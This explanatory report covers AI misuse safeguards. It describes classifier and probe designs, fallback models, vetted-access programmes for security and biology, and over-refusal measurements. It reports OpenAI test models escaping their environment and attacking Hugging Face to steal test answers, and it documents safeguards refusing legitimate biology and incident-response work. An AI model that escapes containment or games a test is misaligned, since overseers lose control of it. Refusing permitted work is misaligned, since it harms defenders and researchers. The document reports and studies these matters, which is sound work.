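A trained model can still make mistakes, and users can trick it, so developers add classifiers that judge the conversation separately. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of rules about what is harmful and acceptable in a particular field, and is separate from Claude's general constitution. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such rules to generate many artificial examples, and trained the classifiers on these along with many harmless requests and answers. When a new danger appears, the developer can revise the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

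In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules to include more detailed exemptions for benign uses, consulted experts, produced new training data, and retrained and tested the classifier (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

The developer also has to choose how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wider margin catches more of the dangerous requests that look almost innocent, and it means someone who gets slightly past the boundary will usually reach only harmless material. But it also blocks more requests from legitimate users.

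The 2025 system had one classifier for requests and another that checked answers as the model wrote them. An early prototype refused far too much. According to Anthropic, the improved version refused an additional 0.38% of harmless queries and raised computing costs by 23.7%. People still cite these figures, but the system has changed a great deal since.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A classifier that checks only the answer can miss harm that is clear only when the question is read with it, for instance when the user has told the model to replace chemical names with code words. They therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads both. It was harder to trick but cost 50% more to run than the older design.

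To reduce computation, they put a lightweight classifier in front of the one that needs more compute. The first classifier screens everything and passes on whatever looks suspicious. It can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads only to a second check.

The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, a small calculation on the numbers that the main model already produces internally as it writes. For each token (a word or part of a word), the probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to score how harmful the exchange seems. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while using the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

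The probe has to score an answer before it is complete, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange, and the beginning of a harmful exchange is often harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore concentrated the training on the points where the probe rated harm most likely. They also averaged its score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger a block.

If the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier and combines the two scores:

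final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores matter because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The table compares the four designs in tests of protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
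|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier followed by an expensive one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system's refusal rate comes from a month of real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. Out of every 2,000 queries, the probe passed about 110 to the classifier and the system flagged one for refusal. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation required.

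Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older design refused only 0.073% in their own test, so the new design seems to account for a small part of that fall. Its main advantages are that it takes little compute and resists attack, though it refuses slightly more than the two intermediate designs. The 0.05% also includes correct refusals, and because it is a share of all queries, it is a poor guide to a biologist's experience.

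The figure also does not describe every later model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as its most capable generally available model, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries and these safeguards covered more topics with a much wider safety margin. Even an accurate classifier that takes little compute can block a lot if the developer sets it cautiously. Anthropic, for example, deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

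Anthropic has since added a check that runs after Claude has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction, appended to the conversation, that makes Claude assess whether the request may have been harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review the case. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

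On Fable 5, this self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That error rate would be high for a filter that blocks answers, but it is easier to accept in a system that selects conversations for review. The detection rates are measured against the other classifier's labels, so they do not account for harmful conversations that both systems missed. Self-assessment happens too late to stop the answer being assessed, but it can reveal misuse that other methods missed and help Anthropic improve its classifiers.

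### What happens to a flagged request

Many of Anthropic's systems respond to a flagged request by falling back to a less capable model. The company reasons that the weaker model can help with most legitimate requests but adds less to what an attacker could already do.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 check every request for offensive cybersecurity, dual-use biology, certain work on developing advanced AI models, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its output. They also check everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a user can trigger a block with a document they did not write.

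When a classifier blocks a request, the system reruns the request on a weaker model from Anthropic's Opus series. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. The rest of the conversation stays with the weaker model unless the user switches back, which may trigger another fallback because the original request is still in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose another model.

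Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, still works this way. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications send flagged cybersecurity queries to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Opus 5. Companies that build their own software on the model have to set up the fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that without a fallback, the model stops and returns a reason.

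The weaker model has its own safeguards, so the user may still get a refusal. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also use fallback. They will scan source code for vulnerabilities, but may send requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests to Opus 4.8. This boundary is close to the one between minimal and meaningful contributions in Irregular's framework. For the React request, a user of Fable 5.2 would probably get Opus 4.8's response.

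Fallback depends on a suitable gap between the two models. The thief loses nothing if the weaker model can write the same exploit and its safeguards allow it, but the company gets little help if that model is much worse at security work. The right fallback model can also differ by field, which is why Fable 5.2 uses Opus 5 for biology and the older Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity.

### The case for judging by content

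Content-based refusal covers every user because a classifier checks all requests, including those from insiders and stolen accounts, which access-based gating does not stop. When the developer discovers a new kind of misuse, it can update the classifier for all users without vetting them again.

Judging by content also works without identity data, which developers often don't have. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on July 1, after the government had lifted the order. By then it had trained a new classifier that could block the behaviour that had concerned the government, whatever the user's nationality.

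Judging requests by their content still raises privacy concerns, because a person or a system has to read the conversations. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, although eligible business customers can avoid this.

Finally, a content rule can treat equivalent requests the same way, whoever sends them. A volunteer who maintains free software gets the same answer as a bank's security team, without needing an employer or a certificate. Actual systems only approximate this, as the two wordings of the credentials request show. Anthropic is also starting to consider "account trust signals" when it refines the safeguards on its Opus models, so two accounts that send the same text may eventually get different answers. Even a perfectly consistent rule would give the company and the thief the same response to the React request, but partial answers and fallback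 make that response more useful to the company than a refusal would be.

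## How do verification programmes decide who gets access?

A company that gets only a partial answer to a security request can try to prove that it is not an attacker. By December 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were running programmes in which security professionals supply evidence about themselves and their work. Approved users get reduced refusals, meaning that the model or its classifiers block less dual-use work. Both companies also had programmes for biology. The entry rules changed several times in less than a year.

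### From invitations to applications

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, so that its safeguards would hinder defenders less. Security teams that wanted an even more permissive model could ask to join a separate, invitation-only programme. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* that by mid-April OpenAI was expanding Trusted Access from a limited group to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers also got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on security tasks.

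Anthropic started with a short list of organisations when it announced Project Glasswing on April 7, giving Claude Mythos Preview to companies including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies ... access to its unreleased Claude Mythos model*). Anthropic said in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it wanted to give the organisations that secure the most critical software time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. It therefore selected members mainly for how much other people depend on their software, and few of them can have needed to prove who they were.

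On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 already in Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare and communications among the new sectors, and cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access. Anthropic was not ready for a general release, which it said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. It planned to add more infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers next.

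Mythos 5 replaced the preview a week later, and Anthropic deployed it through Glasswing, working with the US government. The government's June order took the model offline, and Anthropic later restored it for a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The programme was originally free and covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*. On October 6 Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three tiers and added the Mythos models. Glasswing's members moved into the top tier and did not need new approval for current models. OpenAI also reorganised its programme, which now has two tiers, Blue and Red, and is part of a suite of security products called Daybreak.

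By December, a bug hunter with a passport and a paid account could apply to use Mythos 5.2, the latest model in the series, but with more safeguards than a professional testing firm would face.

### What the tiers allow

According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, its three tiers include the same models but differ in how much work the safeguards allow. OpenAI's tiers also differ in which models they cover, so a Blue member gets reduced refusals on some models but not on the newest ones.

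| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Main evidence | Approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, and confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Proof of identity or business registration; a description of the security work | No default limit; an individual's access covers only that person | Two days |
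| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, attack tools and exploit development | The above, plus proof of professional standing and stricter security controls | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure; research into the most severe techniques | Authority to test such systems; a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow | Up to 25 | No set target |
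| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported models | Identity and intended use; a hardware key for individuals | Those an administrator enables, or one individual | None stated |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | The same on newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber | Organisation, security capabilities and intended work | Those an administrator enables | None stated |

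Most security work needs none of these tiers. Anyone can use Anthropic's general models to review code, repair known flaws and sort security alerts. The programme is for people whose work the safeguards interrupt, such as those trying to confirm that an exploit works.

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, aircraft operating systems and the networks banks use to transfer money. Running such a system does not qualify an organisation, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access. Anthropic reviews every application for the top tier in depth with the US government, so the government helps decide who may use a private company's product.

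Anthropic bans some activities in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. For example, a team with Specialized Access may look for ways into a power grid it has permission to test, but may not use the model to damage the grid.

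Everyone in the programme must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. The default retention period for Mythos models is 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing a system that lets eligible customers store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. OpenAI handles data retention separately, and approval for Daybreak does not include an exemption.

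Anthropic can reject an applicant even when the applicant's identity is not in doubt. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, gives several possible reasons. One is that the organisation's main business is not defence. Another is its legal environment, including the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because the capabilities are more likely to be passed on or put to another use. These criteria address a problem that an identity check cannot, since an honest company can come under pressure from a government or a customer.

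OpenAI's Blue tier covers tasks such as malware analysis, incident response and checking that a repair works, while its Red tier is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. A Blue member who selects GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, gets the same safeguards as someone who has never applied. But Blue members can get reduced refusals on three slightly older models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, if their employer's workspace has Red approval.

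All Red organisations can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but the newer GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval. Its security setup includes a list of the network addresses the customer will connect from. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model that attacked a live server in OpenAI's React demonstration, is still available only to customers who already had it. OpenAI will remove it from its developer interface on February 1, 2027.

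For most organisations, both companies leave the new permissions off until an administrator assigns them to particular people or projects. An employee whose job doesn't involve security therefore keeps the ordinary safeguards, even if the employer has passed the check. Anthropic's Team plan is an exception, because approval there automatically applies to every user. In OpenAI's coding app, an approved user must also turn Daybreak on before making a request.

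### An independent bug hunter applies

Bug hunters look for flaws in other organisations' software and report them, often for a reward. To apply for Defense Access, a bug hunter needs a paid Claude plan and a physical government-issued photo ID. Anthropic may ask for a live selfie taken with a phone. The applicant also describes their work and accepts the programme's terms. Public links, such as a profile on a bug bounty site, can speed up the review, but a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

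This check establishes an individual's identity much more firmly than their occupation. Applicants state what work they do, as people do in a chat, although here the claim is attached to a verified name. The process resembles the light checks that Wybitul proposed for moderate risks.

Independent bug hunting counts as internal use as long as the hunter follows the bounty programme's rules and is not working for a client, so it needs no second approval. Red Team Access and Specialized Access remain closed to individuals. A hunter with Defense Access can ask for help confirming that a flaw is real, but developing an exploit requires Red Team Access. This could be a problem when the best proof of a flaw is a working exploit. The company in the React example would have the same problem, because it cannot test its repair until somebody writes the exploit.

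OpenAI asks individuals for less evidence about their work and more about their account security. According to its troubleshooting guide, applicants need an eligible paid plan and must turn on a setting called Advanced Account Security before they can begin identity verification. They must also own at least one physical security key, a small device that meets the FIDO2 login standard. The key holds a passkey, a cryptographic credential that replaces a password, and nobody should be able to copy the passkey to another device. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify. Members who joined before the rule had until October 1, 2026 to comply.

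The hardware key makes an approved account harder to take over, but Advanced Account Security requires two secure sign-in methods, and the second can be a passkey that works on several devices. The account is then only as secure as the weaker method, though both should resist the fake login pages that steal ordinary passwords.

A bug hunter who passes verification gets Daybreak Blue. The individual application does not offer Red, although OpenAI says some individuals have it as an exception. The hunter can use GPT-6 Sol with reduced refusals, but can use the newest model, the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra, only with the standard safeguards. At Anthropic, the same person could use Mythos 5.2 with Defense-level safeguards.

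People can also lose their approval if they turn off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a qualifying key registered, and they must then verify their identity again. OpenAI also removed access from some individual Blue members because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee they would regain access. Its support staff cannot overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions.

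### A small testing firm applies

A firm that tests other companies' security will usually want Red Team Access, since penetration testing and exploit development are its main work. It must apply from an Enterprise account or Anthropic's developer platform, and an administrator has to submit the application. Anthropic asks for the firm's legal name, address and registration number as well as details about the applicant. An established firm then needs one of these, in its own name:

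- authority to assign numbers in the public catalogue of software flaws, known as CVE
- full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an association of organisations that handle security incidents
- a recent credit in the CVE catalogue for finding a flaw
- a recognised testing accreditation, such as CREST

A small firm with none of these must show that it registered at least a year ago, publishes information about its testing services and employs at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It also needs a client reference, a statement of work or a test report from the past 12 months, with confidential details removed. A new firm or a lone tester cannot meet all these conditions. One recent CVE credit in the firm's name would exempt it from all of them, which favours firms that publish their discoveries over those whose clients insist on secrecy.

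In-house teams must meet more requirements. They need proof of their employer's wider security programme, such as a current certificate or a bug bounty programme that has paid rewards for at least a year. They must name the team's leader, give the team's approximate size and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. They must also supply certificates, public work or a redacted test report.

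All Red Team applicants must attest that they have phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks. An attestation is only the firm's word, so it is weaker evidence than a public registry that Anthropic can check. Much of the other evidence shows skill or standing, but skilled applicants may still intend harm. Still, an attacker who invented a firm would have to maintain it for a year and fabricate staff and clients, which is far more work than inventing a cover story in a chat.

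If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it receives that access while Anthropic considers the rest of the application. A firm that is rejected can reapply after seven days. An approved firm can give access to up to 75 members of the team it named. On the developer platform, every account administrator counts towards this limit, and if the firm exceeds it, all its workspaces lose their special access until it complies again.

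The first approval lets the testing firm use the model only on its own code, products and systems, not on its clients'. To serve clients, the firm must register each service separately, explain who operates the model and what the client receives, and name a company officer who takes responsibility. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week. If approved, the firm may use the model on a client's behalf and provide a report that its staff have reviewed, but the client may not prompt the model or see its raw output.

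Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products in which customers cannot direct the model, but only at the Defense level and with data retention on. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. A firm can get Specialized Access only if it can show that it has authority to test critical systems.

A business administrator applies for OpenAI's Daybreak, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval. OpenAI may ask about the organisation, its security capabilities, the work it wants to do and the account it will use. It also considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, so it weighs the benefit *B* in the decision rule as well as the odds of malice.

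An approved firm may test other organisations' systems if it has explicit permission, but it may not let customers use Daybreak or build it into a product for them. OpenAI directs companies that want to do either to a separate partner programme. Its rules appear to allow a firm's own testers to use Daybreak on a client's system, but OpenAI also describes Daybreak as intended for internal use, so a firm would be wise to confirm that this is allowed before it starts.

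### Giving out results instead of access

Defenders can also benefit from a restricted model without using it directly. In August 2026, Anthropic connected Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans an organisation's code, describes the flaws it finds and suggests repairs. Anthropic reasoned that the riskiest behaviour happens when a malicious person can steer the model. A customer who receives only a list of flaws and patches cannot ask for an exploit. Security companies are building the model into their own products on the same principle. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help protect open-source software.

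In the React example, a scan of this kind could find the flaw and propose a fix, but it would not supply the exploit the company wanted for testing it. The arrangement also carries some risk, because a list of unrepaired flaws is useful to anyone who can write exploits without help.

### Access for biology

Approval under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program changes only the cyber safeguards, so even a team with Specialized Access faces the usual restrictions on biology.

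OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind, its model for life science research, to qualified customers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a separate programme that loosens the safeguards for biologists on its other services. Only select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company are eligible, so the do-it-yourself biologists described earlier cannot apply, however careful their code of ethics is. Eligible institutions request an application through their account representative, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons.

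Anthropic's equivalent is newer. In August 2026 it offered a discounted plan to academic and non-profit laboratories whose principal investigator passed a verification check, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. The check confirmed that someone ran a laboratory. Anthropic accepted this as grounds for a lower price but not for access to the strongest model's dual-use biology capabilities, so researchers in the field still had to rely on the Opus models.

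The Life Sciences Verification Program followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says it lets professionals use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research and development, while all other safeguards remain. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and at that stage only a set of US organisations could use the model.

Life science researchers can now apply to the same programme for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic makes available to "vetted organizations". This wording suggests that a scientist will need an institution's backing, whereas a bug hunter can apply alone. The difference is consistent with the decision rule, since the worst possible harm is greater in biology. Scientists without approval can still use Fable 5.2, with its usual fallback.

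### Checking the use as well as the user

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* separates the review of a proposed use from the review of the person who proposes it. This is useful because a trustworthy chemist may propose something too dangerous to support, and a fraudster may describe a good project. DeepMind also calls for later checks on queries, which can catch uses that the application didn't describe.

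Anthropic and OpenAI review both the user and the intended use, though not always separately. Anthropic checks the user through documents such as a passport or business registration. It checks the use through a description of the work and, for in-house teams, confirmation that somebody authorises each test. The separate approval for client work is the clearest case of a check on use alone, because Anthropic has already accepted the firm by then. Data retention lets Anthropic keep checking after approval, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

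These later checks depend on judging content. Because all of Anthropic's tiers share the same models, the safeguards must distinguish a Defense member's request to validate a flaw from a request to develop an exploit, which only Red Team members may make. If they draw the line badly, Defense members get either too much help or too little. OpenAI gives Blue members no access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, so it can enforce that limit without judging any text. Within the Red tier, it faces the same difficulty as Anthropic, because a professional may be authorised to attack one server but not another.

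Approved users therefore face fewer refusals, but still some. OpenAI relies on both vetting and its existing cyber safeguards to reduce the risk. According to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*, when OpenAI expanded access with GPT-5.5, it continued to block vetted users from malicious work such as hiding inside a compromised system or exploiting third parties' systems without permission. Anthropic warns approved users that they may meet refusals even for work their tier allows, while it tries to reduce false alarms.

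Even after a user is approved for Daybreak, the surrounding system may block a request, slow it down or pass it to a fallback model, or the model itself may refuse to help. OpenAI lists several possible causes, including that the system interpreted the request as offensive or "too ambiguous to safely complete". A request whose purpose is unclear can therefore be turned down even if the user has provided an identity document and bought a hardware key.

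## How often are legitimate users refused, and what does it cost them?

Published refusal rates range from a fraction of one percent of all queries to almost every question in a sensitive field. The low figures come mostly from developers, who average over all their users, and most users never ask about exploits or viruses. Outside testers who give a model only security or biology tasks find much higher rates. Many people have also described refusals that interrupted their work. These accounts can show how refusals affect users but not how often they happen, because people rarely report the requests that were answered.

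### Measurements in cybersecurity

For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In the competition, student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. All the requests had a legitimate purpose, so every refusal was an over-refusal. The models refused 12.2% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often, at 19.5%, followed by GPT-4o at 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 at 6.6%.

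The rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (changing its settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3% of requests about analysing malware and 18.9% of requests about responding to an incident. They refused none about analysing logs. Wording also mattered:

| Conversations | Share refused |
|---|---|
| With terms such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" | 30.5% |
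| Without such terms | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| The same tasks after the researchers removed the claim | 13.7% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |

The drop from 21.8% to 13.7% suggests that the claim itself caused some refusals. However, the researchers appear to have reworded only the requests that the models had refused. A model that answers inconsistently might have accepted some of the original requests on a second attempt, so part of the drop could be due to chance.

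The evidence on wording also comes from fewer conversations than the total. The published percentages imply that about 120 conversations contained the suspicious terms and about 130 contained a claim of authorisation. Conversations with both had the highest refusal rate, at 50%, but there seem to have been only about ten of them.

The researchers then tested whether a few suspicious words could explain the refusals. They trained simple programs to predict which requests the models had refused, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A program that checked only for suspicious terms or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical summary of the request's whole meaning scored 0.827. The models therefore seem to refuse requests whose meaning is close to that of harmful ones, which is a problem for defenders because they have to discuss attacks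 to stop them.

The study appeared in March 2026, but the models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The researchers identified refusals by searching for typical phrases. They also counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals, so some of the 12.2% were partial answers.

For newer models, most of the public evidence on security work describes the safeguards without giving rates. Anthropic says Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 can help with routine security tasks, but tells users to expect high fallback rates. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at cyber work. Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more readily than Opus 5's.

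### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-known case of a refusal during an emergency comes from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 it discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software to run code on one of its machines. The agent gained wider control, collected credentials and moved into several internal computer clusters over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion.

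The responders then had to find out what the agent had done. They planned to have AI agents analyse the entire log of more than 17,000 events, and first tried leading models hosted by other companies. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channels the attacker had used to control the operation. Hugging Face said the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

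The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

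The intruder was a group of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that it had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with their refusals reduced and the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity switched off. The models broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. While the attacking models ran without their usual safeguards, the safeguards on other models obstructed the people investigating the attack.

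Hugging Face's account is testimony, but it is stronger than most because the company described a specific event within days and in technical detail. OpenAI also confirmed that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models when the two made contact. Hugging Face did not say which providers refused, how many requests were blocked, how much time it lost by switching, or whether anyone had tried to get verified access. Because it finished the analysis within hours, the refusals may have done little harm in this case.

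Others drew stronger conclusions than those in the disclosure. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that during an incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". Delangue also worried that a provider might flag the responders' account. Forlini points out that Delangue's business is built around open models and that he has opposed restrictions on them. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, cited the case as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models will do.

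Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to have it vetted and ready before an incident.

### What security professionals report

Security testers often need the kind of help that safeguards are most likely to block. Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group told TechCrunch in the summer of 2026 that a tester has to reproduce a flaw to confirm it. A scan can report a flaw that does not exist or that no attacker could reach, and a working exploit shows that the flaw is real and reachable. If a model finds a possible flaw but will not help reproduce it, the tester has to reproduce it by hand or leave it unconfirmed.

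The engineer who blogs as techtipsy has the same need on a smaller scale. When a public exploit exists for software used in the engineer's product, the engineer has to know whether somebody could adapt it to attack the product. Claude declined to help with this and offered an older model, which also resisted. The engineer had run into such blocks before the one-line repair that prompted the blog post.

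TechCrunch's July article, which OODA Loop summarised, reported that the limits were hindering network defenders as well as researchers who study attacks. Some interviewees complained of inconsistent answers even after they had passed verification. Testers can find another tool for a task the model always refuses, but planning is harder when the model does the task one day and refuses it the next. Interviews cannot show how many verified users have this problem.

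Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, argues that refusals like these generally hinder defenders more than attackers. Most security teams cannot afford to run the strongest models themselves, so they depend on models that a few companies host. When one of these models refuses to explain a working exploit or untangle disguised malware, an analyst has to do the work by hand. Talos calls this extra work the "safety penalty". Attackers avoid it because they can choose an open-weight model that refuses less or remove a model's safety training.

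Talos thinks the penalty used to be worth accepting, since hosted models were far better at reasoning and writing code. But the newest hosted models have tighter safeguards, and open-weight models have closed most of the gap. Talos therefore wants organisations to decide for themselves what their AI may do. They could run a model on their own hardware, or rent servers from a provider that adds no filters. They could also use a gateway that detects when a hosted model refuses and sends the request to a model the organisation controls. Talos also suggests that companies in the same industry could jointly pay for a shared model.

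Talos gives reasons to expect a penalty but does not measure it. It publishes no refusal rates and advises security teams to audit their own. In its main example, Talos says that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face mentions no delay in its disclosure. The alternatives also cost money. Talos acknowledges that hardware is scarce and expensive, that few security teams have the specialists to run it, and that a team with a backup model must maintain two systems.

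Some security vendors have decided that working around refusals is worth the expense. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that refusals are pushing vendors to build products around several models and to host open-weight models themselves. Part of the cost of refusals is therefore extra engineering, which a count of refused requests would not include.

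### Biology questions at Fable 5's launch

Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, and users quickly found absurd examples. According to Silicon Canals, journalists at The Verge and Business Insider saw the system pass questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines, prions and basic cancer mechanisms to the weaker Opus 4.8. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation's global health division, reported that the classifier triggered at the start of new Claude Code sessions, in some cases after the researcher had typed only "Hello".

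The classifiers also read files and stored memories, so material from the researcher's own projects, rather than the greeting, may have set them off. If so, changing the question would not have helped, and people who work on disease every day would have been the most likely to have trouble.

Anthropic said in the launch announcement that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

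On their own questions, independent testers found higher rates than Anthropic's average of under 5% of sessions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collects their results:

| Test | What it contains | How often Fable 5 refused or fell back |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Ten tests of economically useful tasks | About 8% of tasks, mostly science questions |
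| Humanity's Last Exam | Exam questions | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Questions from the blocked fields | Nearly 100% |

Testers wrote these questions to measure ability, so refusing them can rarely have prevented harm. However, difficult science makes up far more of the tests than of ordinary conversations, so the tests are not a representative sample of what users ask.

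Falling back to another model makes a large difference. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the safeguards blocked. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a wrong answer, the score fell to 55.56%, so Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered blocked questions amounting to about 38% of all the questions. A user who asked one of those in Anthropic's own apps lost almost nothing, but a user of the developer interface got no answer unless they had set up a fallback.

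Performance fell more on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, the system passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the switch may not explain the whole difference. In Claude Code, the switch appeared only in a separate log, so testers had to search for it to find out which model had done the work.

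Average scores can hide almost all of the effect of refusals. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, its overall score for Fable 5 fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of the tasks came from the blocked fields.

### The August revision

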